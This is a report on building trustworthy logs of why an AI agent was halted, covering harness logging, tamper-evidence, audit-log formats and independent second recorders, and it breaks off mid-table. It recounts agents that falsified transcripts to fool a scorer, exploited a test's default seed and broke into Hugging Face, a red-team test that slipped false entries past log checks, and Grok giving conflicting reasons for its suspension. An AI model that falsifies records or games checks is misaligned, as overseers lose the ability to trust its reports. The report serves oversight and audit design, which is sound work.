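# Trustworthy records of why an AI system was halted

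## What a halt record is for, and what can go wrong with it

A halt record is the part of an AI system's log that covers what triggered a halt, who or what ordered it, on what evidence, and what actually stopped running. A halt may end a single task or shut down every copy of a model. People usually consult the record because something went wrong, and they often have no other way to find out what happened. The methods for making such a record trustworthy come largely from older work on computer security and financial auditing.

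### Agents, harnesses and logs

Many of these systems are AI agents. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A language model alone only produces text, so a program around it, called the harness, turns the text into action. The harness sends the model a task and a list of tools. The model replies with a request, for example to delete a file. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the list of messages so far, and sends the whole list back. The loop ends when the model signals that it has finished or when the loop reaches a maximum number of steps.

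The harness usually logs its own actions, as a series of entries, each with a sequence number, a time and some content. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks and found that in every one, only the harness wrote to the log.

### Kinds of halt

In an invented example, a software company sets a coding agent to delete outdated test files from its code repository. A rule in the harness permits twenty deletions per run. When the agent requests a twenty-first, the harness blocks the request and ends the run, which is a halt by automatic rule.

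The run could have ended differently, for example if an engineer had noticed the agent deleting the wrong files and ordered it to stop. OpenAI gave a similar order on a larger scale in early July 2026, when it paused a number of evaluations to deal with a security hole that its agents had exploited. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the pause. OpenAI had let the three outside researchers study a break-in later that month, in which its agents got into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

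A resource limit can also end a run. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lets developers cap how many turns an agent takes or how much it spends, and operating systems kill programs that use too much memory. The machine might instead lose power after the nineteenth deletion. This is a crash rather than a halt, since no person or rule stopped the agent, but it looks much the same from the outside because the deletions stop and the log ends.

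The markers that ordinary software leaves behind are poor at telling these cases apart. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs in isolated containers, reports exit code 137 when the operating system kills a program for using too much memory. Google Cloud's troubleshooting guide treats the code as a sign of exactly that. But the number is just 128 plus 9, the Linux signal for a forced kill, and the software firm Middleware points out that a manual kill, a failed health check or a shutdown of the machine can produce it as well. One number can thus follow a resource limit, a human order, an automatic rule or a failure. (Kubernetes also reports a reason in words, and only the reason "OOMKilled" confirms a memory kill.)

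According to Anthropic's documentation, a run in its agent toolkit that hits the turn limit returns the label "error_max_turns" and a field named "stop_reason". That field describes how the model's last message ended before the limit took effect, so anyone who reads it as the reason the run stopped will report the wrong cause. A large archive may not explain a halt either. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts but could not establish why many of the agents stopped at once on 12 July.

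### The readers and their questions

The operator, the company that runs the agent, mostly wants to know whether it can safely restart the agent and whether the limit of twenty was sensible. An investigator wants to know the sequence of events and which parts of it rest on the operator's word alone. A regulator wants to know whether the company met its duties, including any duty to report. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes that companies currently decide how, when and what to report after such incidents, though governments are demanding change. A court wants to know whether the entries are genuine and who had authority over the system. The injured party, here perhaps a customer whose files were among the twenty, wants to know whether someone could have stopped the agent sooner.

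Of these five, only the operator normally holds the record. In a dispute, the operator's conduct is also in question, so a record that satisfies the operator's engineers may be of little use to anyone else.

### Three meanings of "why"

All five readers ask why the system stopped, and the word covers three separate questions.

One question about a halt is what triggered it, and a sound log is enough to answer that. In the invented case, the trigger was the twenty-first deletion request, which exceeded a rule's limit of twenty.

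A log can also settle who decided, provided it covers the right decision. When a rule triggers the halt, the decision was made earlier, by whoever set the limit and whoever approved it. Decisions to let a system keep running matter too, and a record that begins with the halt would miss them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June to suspicious activity by its agents, and that on-call staff determined that the evaluation did not need to stop.

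In a halt record, "who decided" has a limited meaning. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a constructed case in which an agent's chat interface logs that a user confirmed an email. The entry shows only that the interface registered a confirmation under that user's account. It does not show what the person understood or intended.

The remaining question is why the agent tried to delete a twenty-first file at all. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) sorts the possible causes into three types. System-related causes lie in how developers built the system, for example in its training data. Contextual causes lie in what the agent encountered while running, such as a planted instruction in a file it read. Cognitive causes are failures like misunderstanding the request. The log may contain the planted instruction, or a passage in which the model reasons about "old" files.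 Both would be useful evidence, but neither would prove the cause. The paper therefore calls for system documentation, access to the system and information about its tools in addition to activity logs.

Asking an AI system why it was halted is no substitute for a record. In August 2025 the social network X suspended the account of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, and gave no official explanation. According to RTHK's *AI chatbot Grok left smarting by Gaza 'genocide' row* (2025), Grok told users that it was suspended for its statements about Gaza, but also gave technical bugs and the platform's rules on hateful conduct as reasons. Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and said that Grok did not know the reason. Musk's version may well be right, but it also came without a record that an outsider could check. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a design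 for agent logs, has harness code do the recording because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted.

### What can spoil the record

A record can fail in six respects. It has *integrity* if its entries have not changed since the recorder wrote them, and *completeness* if every event that should have produced an entry did so. *Order* means that the sequence of entries matches the sequence of events. *Attribution* means that a reader can trace each entry to the person or component behind it. A *durable* entry survives a crash or a loss of power. *Availability* means that those entitled to read the record can get hold of it. Different causes damage different properties:

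| Cause | In the deletion case | Properties lost |
|---|---|---|
| A crash | Power fails while the last three entries are still in memory, or after a later entry has reached the disk ahead of an earlier one | Durability; order |
| An agent with write access | The agent changes "21 deletions requested" to "12", or adds an entry that looks like the harness's | Integrity; attribution |
| An operator with something to hide | The company hands over a copy without the entry in which a manager raised the limit, or hands over nothing | Completeness; availability |
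| An outside attacker | An intruder rewrites entries, signs one with an engineer's stolen key, or erases the log | Integrity; attribution; availability |
| An event outside the recorder's reach | The agent deletes files through a shell script, while the recorder logs only calls to the delete tool | Completeness |

Ordinary software faults cause much of this damage. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports that when several processes wrote to one log at the same time, the log silently lost 9.66% of its records with two writers and 31.32% with eight. Twelve lines also came out broken, and software that reads such a log may skip broken lines without warning. In the July 2026 incident, Wijk and colleagues found that most of the transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity, partly because containers had reset.

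Agents have also tampered with records in practice. The agents in that incident believed, wrongly, that an automated scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, so they researched ways to falsify them. They developed a technique for running one command while the transcript showed another, and about 7% of the transcripts contained at least one such falsified entry. The examples the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. The investigators saw no agent succeed in editing a transcript after the fact, though they could not rule it out. Weak separation inside an agent's software makes tampering easier. In all four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested, the code that controls access to files ran with the same privileges as the code that processes incoming text.

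An outside attacker may not need to touch the log to undermine it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* lists several indirect methods, including flooding the harness with events, overflowing the log's buffer, and steering the agent onto a channel that nobody logs. The paper's design treats a compromised harness and an operator who can rewrite the store as out of scope. That scope is reasonable for a company defending itself against intruders, but a court or an injured party may worry most about the operator.

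Omissions by a faulty recorder are the hardest to notice. SWE-agent, a popular coding harness, can handle only one tool call at a time. If a model's reply contains several, SWE-agent rejects it and tells the model to send just one, but the saved log includes neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, Dai and colleagues found records that looked complete and orderly but were missing tool calls, for this or a similar reason.

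### Hashes, codes and signatures

Three cryptographic tools recur in schemes for protecting a log. A *hash* is a short fingerprint that a standard function computes from any text, and nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same one. The function SHA-256 turns "hello" into 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into 64 characters beginning 185f8db3. If an auditor notes the hash of the entry "21 deletions requested" on the day of the halt, and someone later changes "21" to "12", the entry's hash will no longer match the note. But anyone can compute a hash, so an agent that can alter both the entry and a hash stored beside it can also replace the hash with one that matches the altered entry.

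A *message authentication code* (MAC) adds a secret key. The recorder and the auditor share the key, and the recorder computes a short tag from the key and the entry. An agent that changes 21 to 12 cannot compute the new tag without the key, so the auditor's check will fail. This works only while the key stays secret. The cybersecurity test in the July 2026 incident used a MAC to generate its answers, and Wijk and colleagues describe how the agents worked out that the test relied on a default seed and then reproduced the answers. A MAC is also weak evidence for a third party, because the auditor holds the same key and could have produced the tag.

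A *digital signature* solves that last problem with a pair of keys. The recorder signs with a private key that it alone holds, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An expert working for the owner of the deleted files could verify the signature on "21 deletions requested" without being able to forge one. The protection ends if an intruder takes over the recorder and its private key, because they can then sign whatever they like.

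These tools make a log *tamper-evident*, meaning that a reader can detect a changed entry, but they don't prevent the change. A *tamper-resistant* log makes entries hard to change, for instance because its storage accepts new entries and rejects edits to old ones. Writers often blur the two. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) puts both append-only storage and hash chains under "tamper-resistant logging", although hash chains only make changes detectable. The difference matters because if an intruder wipes a log that is only tamper-evident, the reader may learn that entries are missing but never learn what was in them.

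### Integrity is not completeness

Both kinds of protection begin only once an entry exists, so they don't guarantee that the entry is true. To demonstrate this, Dai and colleagues gave one harness a hash chain, a log in which each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, and made the harness write false records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

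Zhao gives a short proof that no better seal would have helped with the omissions. Suppose the agent and the team running it write the only log and may leave things out. In one possible history, the agent sent two emails, both with permission. In another, it also sent a third without permission, and the log omits it. The two logs are identical, signatures included, so any rule that judges from the log alone must return the same verdict for both. "Every email had permission" is false in the second history and "some email lacked permission" is false in the first, so the only verdict that is never wrong is "undecidable".

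Disproving a claim is easier, since a single authentic entry can be enough. A verified log of twenty deletions is enough to disprove a claim that the agent deleted nothing, but it cannot establish that the agent deleted only twenty files. For that, a reader needs a count from a source that neither the agent nor the team running it controls, such as another company's storage service.

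## What to write down when a system is stopped

An operator has to choose the fields of a halt record in advance, because nobody can measure afterward how long a process took to stop. The nuclear industry had to tighten its records in the 1980s after a shutdown that nobody could fully explain.

### Lessons from reactors and cars

A reactor trip is an emergency shutdown. An automatic system or an operator can trigger one, and in both cases circuit breakers open and cut the power that holds the control rods out of the core.

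On 22 February 1983, low water in a steam generator set off an automatic trip signal at Unit 1 of the Salem plant in New Jersey. An operator tripped the reactor by hand at almost the same moment. The plant's procedures required staff only to determine the cause of a trip before restarting, so nobody investigated further. Three days later another automatic signal came, and both breakers failed to open. An operator shut the reactor down by hand about 30 seconds later.

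Engineers then wanted to know whether the breakers had also failed on 22 February and the operator's quick reaction had hidden the fault. The plant knew the trigger for the shutdown, but it had not kept the sequence-of-events printout, which would have shown whether the automatic signal or the operator had stopped the reactor. *Review of Licensee and Applicant Responses to NRC Generic Letter 83-28* (1985), which the contractor SAIC wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), concludes that nobody could judge whether the trip system had worked that day.

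The NRC's *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1983), a letter to US reactor operators, called for plants to collect enough data to fully understand an unscheduled shutdown, including how the safety equipment had responded, before restarting. One item asked each plant to describe what its recorders monitored, how finely they could separate events in time, how they displayed and kept the data, and what powered them.

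*Post-Trip Review* (Schuyler, 1984) describes the recording equipment at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. The main recorder could separate events 2.3 milliseconds apart and ran on an uninterruptible power supply. The list of signals that start a printout on the plant's computer is more useful to anyone designing a halt record. It has separate items for the manual trip switches, each automatic cause and the breakers themselves. A printout like that could have settled the question at Salem.

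Under the guidelines SAIC's reviewers used, a recorder should distinguish events about 100 milliseconds apart, measurements should run from five minutes before a trip to at least ten minutes after it, and the data should be kept for the life of the plant. A plant with coarser equipment could argue that its equipment was good enough. The Watts Bar plant in Tennessee could distinguish events 4 milliseconds apart, but the reviewers still found its data inadequate because it did not record all the listed parameters and some of its measurements covered only the 10 seconds on either side of a trip.

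Rules for automated cars also require a separate entry for each change of control. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires cars to log each time the system is activated or deactivated and each time it asks the driver to take over, with the time and, where appropriate, the reason. California's rules for testing self-driving cars have required companies to report disengagements, in which the automated system hands over control or a human takes it, including who initiated each one and what caused it. Companies write these reports themselves afterwards, so they are more like incident reports than logs.

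### A filled-in record

Suppose that the software company in the deletion case has replaced its limit of twenty deletions per run with a limit on speed. Its coding agent may now delete at most 50 files in any 10 minutes. On 18 November 2026 the agent requests a 51st deletion inside that window, and the harness blocks the request and halts the agent. A good record of the halt would look like this, with all times in UTC:

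| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Request to delete tests/data/garcia_invoice.csv |
| Rule and version | "Deletion rate", version 4, which the head of engineering approved on 2 November 2026 |
| Threshold and measured value | Limit: 50 in any 10 minutes. Measured: 50 completed and 1 requested in 8 minutes 42 seconds |
| Evidence | Log entries 1,204 to 1,391, with their hash |
| Ordered by | The harness, under the rule; no person gave an order |
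| Scope of the order | The main agent process, one child agent, and the agent's credential for the code repository |
| Time of order | 14:10:52.318 |
| Time of receipt | 14:10:52.331, by the program that manages the agent's processes |
| Time of effect | Main process 14:10:52.904; child agent 14:10:55.120; credential 14:11:31.450 |
| What kept running | A build job that the agent had started at 14:09:40; it finished at 14:16:05 |
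| Confirmation | At 14:20:00 neither process was running, the repository refused the credential, and the 51st file was still there |
| System's own statement | In a separate entry, labelled as a statement |

The record needs to include the rule's version, because the company may change the rule the following week. An investigator who tested the halt against a later limit of 100 would wrongly conclude that the harness had malfunctioned. The record also needs the name of the person who approved the limit, because when a halt is automatic, that approval is the human decision behind it.

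With the threshold and the measured value, a reader can check whether the harness applied the rule correctly. If the harness had counted a failed deletion and its retry as two deletions, the reader would find fewer than 50 completed deletions in the entries listed as evidence, and so discover the bug. This check only works if the record defines what it counts, so the example separates completed deletions from requested ones. The reader can use the hash of the evidence to confirm that those entries are the ones the harness had at the time.

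When a person orders the halt, the evidence is whatever that person had seen, such as an alert or a customer's complaint, along with their reason in their own words. The "Ordered by" field should give the person's account and role, and it must accept more than one order. At Salem, an automatic signal and an operator's action came almost together, and anyone filling in a form with room for only one cause would have had to choose between them.

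The scope matters because an agent is often more than one process. Stopping the main process may leave child agents at work, and a credential that remains valid will serve any program that holds a copy. Each item therefore needs its own time of effect. In the example, the agent's main process stopped within 0.6 seconds of the order, but the credential worked for another 39 seconds. An investigator would want to look closely at what the repository accepted during that time. (The three kinds of time can come from different machines, whose clocks may disagree.)

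People tend to leave out what kept running, because a component can send a stop order without checking what is still running afterwards. The build job in the example was harmless, but it could have been publishing a release. Confirmation means that someone or something checked the state of the system after the order was sent, rather than assuming the order had worked. If nobody checked, the field should read "not checked", because a blank could also mean that the check found nothing or that the entry was lost.

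### The system's own explanation

After the halt, an engineer might ask the coding agent why it stopped, and the agent might answer, "I had finished the clean-up." That answer is false but still worth keeping, because it might show that the agent misread its task or had no information about the rule. Grok's conflicting accounts of its suspension illustrate why such an answer should not go in the trigger field.

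The safe arrangement is a separate entry with the engineer's exact question, the model's exact answer, the time and the model version. The time matters because text the model produced just before the 51st request may contain traces of a planted instruction, while an answer given ten minutes later is a reconstruction that the engineer's wording may have shaped.

Designers of agent logs disagree about whether to keep the model's reasoning. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) leaves it out, arguing that its form varies between providers and versions, that it raises privacy and intellectual-property concerns, and that a provider's contract may forbid logging it. These are good reasons to exclude the reasoning from a record that many people will read, but weaker reasons to discard it after a halt, when an investigator may have little other evidence of what the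 agent was trying to do.

### Where existing formats would put a halt

Several groups have proposed standard formats for agent logs. They designed these formats mainly to record single actions and permissions, so a halt is easier to record in some than in others.

The Agent Flight Recorder describes each action in eight fields:

- intent, meaning the tool and arguments that the model proposed
- policy evaluation, with the rules that applied, their version and their verdicts
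- human approval
- execution, meaning the command that actually ran
- effects
- context provenance, such as the documents the agent had read
- code provenance, meaning the versions of the software involved
- delegation provenance, meaning which agent asked for the action

The 51st deletion would fit the eight fields well. The intent field would hold the file's path, and the policy field would hold the rule, its version and the verdict "deny". The halt that ended the run would be harder to record because no field is meant for its scope or for when each part took effect. A developer would have to log it as if it were one more action.

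The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, hosts two other proposals. Both are drafts, and their requirements may still change. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) requires eleven fields, including the agent's identity and version, the type of action and its outcome. In this format, the example would need two entries: a tool call with the outcome "denied" and a "session_end" event with the trigger "policy". If an engineer had stopped the agent, the trigger would be "manual", and another field could hold the engineer's reason.

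But both the trigger and that further field are optional, so a log could satisfy the format and show only that the session ended. The word "policy" also doesn't identify which rule applied. A developer could add the missing details, since software following the draft should preserve fields it does not recognise, but another company's software would not be able to interpret them.

Sharif's format also replaces the arguments of every tool call with a hash to protect privacy. In the draft's worked example, a payment agent calls a tool that screens people against sanctions lists, and the hash of the arguments begins e3b0c442, as the SHA-256 hash of an empty text does. The hash is presumably a placeholder, but a reader who did not recognise it could not tell whether the agent had screened anyone.

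The other proposal began as *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026). An IETF working group has since adopted it and replaced it with a successor called AIMS. The July text (IETF, 2026) requires audit events to record at least the agent's identity, the user or system it acts for, the tool or resource, the requested action and the decision on it, the time and a request identifier, any risk assessment behind the decision, and "remediation or revocation events and their cause". The draft's examples of remediation include ending a session and reducing an agent's privileges, so a halt would usually count. This is the only one of the three formats that requires the cause to be recorded.

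Its weakness is the fourth item, which a log could satisfy by recording that the agent asked to delete a file, without recording which file. Zhao found the same gap in the September version of AIMS and pointed out that the security group OWASP asks developers to log the arguments that determine an action's effect. A companion draft, the IETF's *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (2026), partly fixes the problem. Its records commit cryptographically to the exact bytes of the request that the system authorised, so nobody could later substitute another file's name unnoticed.

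None of the three formats has a field for what kept running or for a check that the halt worked. A company that adopts one would have to add both.

### Finding the halt again

Named fields also make a long log easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this by planting failures in simulated agent runs and querying the logs. They measured precision, the share of results that were correct.

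In one scenario, a malicious instruction in a document led an agent to a destructive action, and the task was to find the safety rule that had evaluated the action. A text search of a plain log returned 79 matches, only one of which was correct (a precision of 0.013). A query on the rule field returned only the correct entry (a precision of 1.0). A second task was to find whether another agent had delegated the action. The text search returned all 13 delegation events, only one of which was correct (0.077), while the structured query again had a precision of 1.0.

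These figures probably overstate the benefit. The researchers chose both the failures and the queries, and the queries for the two methods were not equivalent. The structured query asked for one rule by name, while the text search looked for any mention of a guardrail or policy evaluation. An experienced investigator would have narrowed the search. When the task was simply to find the event showing that the agent had read a "staging" configuration, the text search returned two events, one of them correct. The paper acknowledges that its baseline was plain logging, not a mature audit system, and that part of the improvement comes from the software that ran the queries.

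The test still suggests that text search works poorly when a word such as "guardrail" appears all over a log, and words such as "stop" and "error" are probably at least as common in a coding agent's log. If halts have their own entry type, with the rule in a named field, an operator can list every halt under version 4 of the deletion rule without guessing how the harness worded it.

### How much detail to keep

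Saving storage is a weak reason to leave fields out. In the same study, a plain entry took 272 bytes and a full structured entry took 512, so a million full entries would fill about half a gigabyte. Recording a typical event took about 48 microseconds, up from 20 for the plain log, which hardly matters when a tool call takes far longer. Complete prompts and tool outputs can be much larger, and Sharif's draft recommends keeping each entry under 64 kilobytes.

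Privacy is a stronger reason to leave content out of the log. The path of the 51st file includes a customer's surname, and an agent that handles email or medical files would log far more sensitive material. Some vendors therefore leave such content out. Solace's *Managing Audit and Compliance*, the documentation for one agent product, states that tool arguments, prompts and model responses never reach the product's audit stream. The injured customer could then learn from that stream that the agent had deleted files, but not whether theirs were among them.

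Hashing the arguments, as Sharif does, is a compromise with two drawbacks. Anyone who can guess a path can hash the guess and compare, so hashing a predictable file name gives little privacy. And if the company loses the original text, nobody can recover it from the hash. Sharif allows companies to keep the raw data in a separate system with its own access controls, and a halt record that omits arguments depends on such a store.

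The Agent Flight Recorder can encrypt the content of each event under a separate key and store it apart from the log. An auditor who needs three events out of a thousand receives three keys and cannot read the rest. This protection depends on everyone cooperating, because a court that obtained the key for a whole batch could open every event in it. It still looks like the best available option for the deletion case, since it keeps the file names without showing them to everyone who reads the log.

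Too much detail can also make the important facts hard to find. Diablo Canyon's main recorder monitored more than 1,300 signals, and the sample printout that Schuyler enclosed consists largely of a few feedwater pump alarms switching on and off. After each trip, the plant's procedures required staff to examine the whole printout, copy the relevant events to a review sheet and keep that sheet for the life of the plant. A halt record can likewise summarize an agent's log on one page and point to the full entries.

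If a record has too little detail, no later work can repair the damage. In one of Zhao's constructed cases, an auditor must decide whether a person authorised an email. The agent's entry lacks the identifier that would link it to other records, and the authorisation server has lost its log for that hour. No surviving record shows an authorisation, but there may have been one, so the auditor can't reach a verdict. An operator can restrict or delete surplus detail later, though it remains a privacy risk until then.

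One way to limit that risk is to keep full detail only briefly. SAIC's guideline called for recorders that continually updated their data and kept the data from around a trip. An agent's recorder could similarly hold complete arguments and outputs for a short rolling period, save them permanently if a halt occurs, and otherwise reduce them to a summary. The rolling period has to be at least as long as the period the halt rule measures. If the limit is 50 deletions in 10 minutes, a five-minute buffer could lose the details of the earliest deletions that counted towards the halt.

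## Who should write the record

An operator should decide who writes the halt record before deciding how to protect it, because a hash chain protects a false record as well as a true one. This happened in the 28 runs that Dai and colleagues falsified.

### What one writer's record is good for

The same researchers searched the source code of the sixteen frameworks in their audit for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. None keeps one. Three keep a lasting audit log that is useful only to a reader who trusts the framework, and the other thirteen lack even that. AI models did the scoring, and people rechecked a sample of the scores only for other properties. But the models had to cite a file and line for each score, and a model from a second company also found no such record. The audit covers only frameworks with public source code, which excludes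 Anthropic's Claude Code.

SWE-agent's ordinary records lacked 37 of the model's 412 tool calls (9%), and 19 of the 28 records had gaps. Of the missing calls, 21 came when the model made several calls at once, and 14 included an argument that SWE-agent rejects. The researchers could not explain the other two.

A careful reader cannot make up for a missing second writer. Dai and colleagues altered copies of 115 records by removing, changing or inventing an entry. They showed the altered and clean copies to three AI models and a panel of people, who had to say which ones someone had altered:

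| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Clean copies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 56 of 115 | 6 of 115 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 56 of 115 | 23 of 115 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98 of 115 | 48 of 115 |
| Human panel, by majority | 42 of 115 | 11 of 115 |

Claude was the best at telling altered records from clean ones, but it still missed half of the alterations. Gemini caught most of them but also wrongly flagged about two in five clean records.

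Omissions give a reader the least evidence that a record was falsified. In another test, the researchers asked Claude whether records were faithful, including the ones their harness had falsified during the run. Claude doubted all 14 records in which the harness had invented a report of passing tests, with no test output to support it. It doubted only 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply, and it also doubted 5 of the 13 faithful records.

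The harness's record is still useful for debugging. From such records, Claude correctly identified the software fault at issue in 91% of runs.

### Why stronger cryptography does not help

Zhao's proof about the unlogged third email also applies to deletions. If the agent deletes a customer's invoice and the harness doesn't record it, the log is the same as if the agent had never deleted the invoice, so no signature on that log can prove that the agent deleted only outdated test files.

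A checkpoint, a signed summary of the log that an outside party holds, does not help either. The outside party can use it to show that nobody has changed the entries since it was signed, but the invoice's deletion was never logged.

The proof assumes that the *audited party*, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, never records an action it did not take. This assumption is generous, since Dai and colleagues easily made a harness invent things. But it makes the result stronger, because even a party that never invents anything cannot prove from its own log that it left nothing out.

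Avoiding the proof's conclusion requires a second writer, and Zhao's assumptions about that writer are demanding. It must be outside the audited party's control and accurately record whatever passes through it, and the audited party must be unable to alter or forge its entries. The second writer must also cover every way the agent can act. If the agent can delete files through a script that bypasses the second writer, the same problem returns.

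The second writer's record also has to identify who acted. In one of Zhao's constructed cases, a mail gateway shows four emails from an agent's account while the agent's signed log shows three. The verdict on the fourth email is still "undecidable", because a person might have used the same account. Similarly, if engineers share the coding agent's credential, a repository's count of 51 deletions won't show who made the last one. Giving the agent its own credential avoids this with little effort.

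### Comparing two accounts

Dai and colleagues built a second writer and measured how much it helped. One part is a proxy that relays messages between the harness and the model and logs each request and reply. The other part logs the processes that start and the files that change on the agent's machine. Together they produce a ledger outside the harness.

The researchers compared the ledger with the harness's record in both directions. Anything that appears only in the ledger is an omission, such as a request for a 51st deletion that the harness never saved. Anything that appears only in the record is an invention or a rewrite, such as a reply in which the model says it has finished. Each check misses what the other finds, because a harness can add a false entry without removing a true one. On the 28 runs that had fooled the hash chain, the two checks found all 14 omissions and all 14 inventions.

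In a harder test, the checks read one record at a time, as an auditor would, and the records came from runs with a different model. They detected 109 of 115 alterations. The false alarms are harder to judge because the researchers wrote part of the checks' list of exemptions after seeing these records. The checks need exemptions because a harness legitimately writes some text that never reaches the model. With only the exemptions named beforehand, the second check wrongly flagged 37 of the 115 clean records.

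They therefore did 84 new runs with a third company's model and set every rule in advance. The checks detected 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for inventions and rewrites flagged none of the 84 clean records. The check for omissions flagged 15 clean records, but SWE-agent really had lost calls in those. This result deserves more weight than the earlier, larger one.

The researchers also gave a model the rules and the ledger and asked it to get false entries past the checks. All 65 attempts that used new wording failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record succeeded, because the checks tested only whether the ledger contained the sentence, not how often. A one-line fix blocked the repeated sentences in a second round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

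Logging only the model's traffic would not have been enough. In 11 runs, a harness changed a failed test result to a pass before it reached the model or the record, so the false result entered the ledger through the proxy. The other half of the ledger logged the test program's exit code, which showed the failure in all 11 runs and raised no false alarm in 14 honest ones.

The last tool output of a run never goes back to the model, so it doesn't pass through the proxy, and the checks exempt it. One of the two alterations missed in the 84-run test was a change to this output. The gap matters especially for halts, because when the harness blocks the 51st deletion and ends the run, its explanation is in that last output. The ledger could confirm that the model issued the deletion request and that the file survived, but the only evidence for the stated reason for the halt would be the harness's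 own record.

The experiments covered five harnesses and tasks of at most seven minutes, so nobody yet knows how the checks perform on runs that last for days. They also relied on the operator to run the ledger honestly. That is fine if the operator wants to check its own harness, but an outsider in a dispute with the operator needs someone outside the company to write the record, because in Zhao's terms the team that runs the agent is part of the audited party.

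### Where a recorder can sit

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a proposed specification for controlling what agents do, compares several positions for a component that checks and records an agent's actions. The main trade-off in Errico's ratings, which are judgments rather than measurements, is that the positions where an action's meaning is clearest are often the easiest to bypass.

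A recorder inside the harness can capture the most information, including the user's request, the conversation, the tool call and the verdict of any rule the harness applies. It adds little delay, though developers have to keep it working as the framework changes. In the deletion case, it would record both the 51st request and the reason for refusing it.

A recorder in the harness cannot track what a shell command does once the agent runs it, as Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *AgentSight*. The log might show that the agent ran a clean-up script, but not whether the script deleted one file or a thousand. The recorder also shares memory with the software it is recording, a weakness that *Epistemic Guard* (2026) acknowledges in its own in-process version. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) contrasts this arrangement with operating systems, where the kernel writes the audit trail rather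 than the program under audit. Pirch and colleagues tampered with the log files of three of the four agents they tested, and agents falsified some transcript entries in the July 2026 incident.

The simplest alternative is to have a separate process write the record. *Epistemic Guard* places one between the harness and the servers that run the agent's tools. For each call it records one of four outcomes: the tool finished, the tool reported an error, the server rejected the call before running it, or the server crashed partway through. After a halt, this helps an investigator work out whether the last call took effect. In tests by Dai and colleagues, the proxy between harness and model added only about a millisecond per call.

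A separate process can record only what passes through it. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes a recorder that logged shell commands but missed everything the agents did with their built-in file tools. Its designers added the agent's own event stream as a second source, which filled the gap but meant that the agent's software was again writing part of the record.

What the record contains also depends on where the recording process sits. If the harness applies the deletion rule, it blocks the 51st request before it reaches the tool. A recorder on the tool side therefore logs fifty deletions and nothing after them, while one on the model side logs the request but not what happened to it.

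The kernel, the core of the operating system, is much harder to avoid, since programs have to go through it to open files or start other programs. On Linux, eBPF lets small monitoring programs run inside the kernel. Zheng and colleagues use it to log an agent's actions and capture its exchanges with the model before encryption. Their recorder slowed three coding tasks by 2.9% on average.

That recorder follows only the agent and the processes it starts, and it links an action to a model's reply if the two occur within half a second or so. It could miss a scheduled job that the agent set up to run hours later, which matters for halts because such a job can run after the agent has stopped. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, label the files an agent writes, so that the recorder can trace a later program that uses them back to the original exchange. Their version slowed three similar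 tasks by 4.5% to 8%, and they have not yet measured how often the labels spread too far or miss a link.

A kernel recorder would show fifty deletions and no 51st, which is good evidence that the block worked, but it would not show the rule behind the block. It would record the 51st request only if it also captured the model's traffic, as these two systems do. Its coverage needs checking too. Pirch and colleagues warn that a monitor attached to one process can miss its child processes and containers, and neither of the two eBPF papers lists file deletion among the operations its system records. The operator also needs control of the machine, which customers of a hosted agent don't have.

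A gateway is a server that the agent's calls must pass through to reach other services. It captures each call with its arguments and takes little work to install, but Errico notes that it does not capture local file access or shell commands. If the coding agent deletes files on its own disk, the gateway records nothing. If the agent deletes them through the repository's online service, the gateway captures the fifty deletions but not the request that the harness blocked.

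An operator can make a gateway harder to bypass. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes three measures, from weakest to strongest: checking the agent's configuration for tools that bypass the gateway, giving the agent no other route out of its network, and keeping all passwords and keys on the gateway, so that a call that bypasses it arrives without credentials. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes recorders that number the events on each channel in sequence, so that a missing entry leaves a visible gap. This protection covers only the channels that have a recorder.

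The model provider often already has a copy of the traffic. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls from their 84 runs, and each matched the ledger byte for byte. These copies are valuable to an outsider because the operator cannot alter them. They would show the request for the 51st deletion, but not whether the file was deleted.

The provider's copies require nothing from the operator, but they may be unavailable when someone needs them. The researchers fetched theirs within 24 hours, while a lawsuit may start years later. With two other harnesses, the provider returned copies of only about 73% of the calls. The copies are also not independent if the provider is the operator, as OpenAI was in the July 2026 incident.

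### Choosing writers for the deletion case

The deletion case involves three separate facts: the model asked for a 51st deletion, the rule refused it, and the file survived. If the harness applies the rule, the recorders divide those facts as follows:

| Recorder | The request | The rule's verdict | The file's survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the harness | Yes | Yes | Only by the harness's account |
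| Separate process, model side | Yes | No | No |
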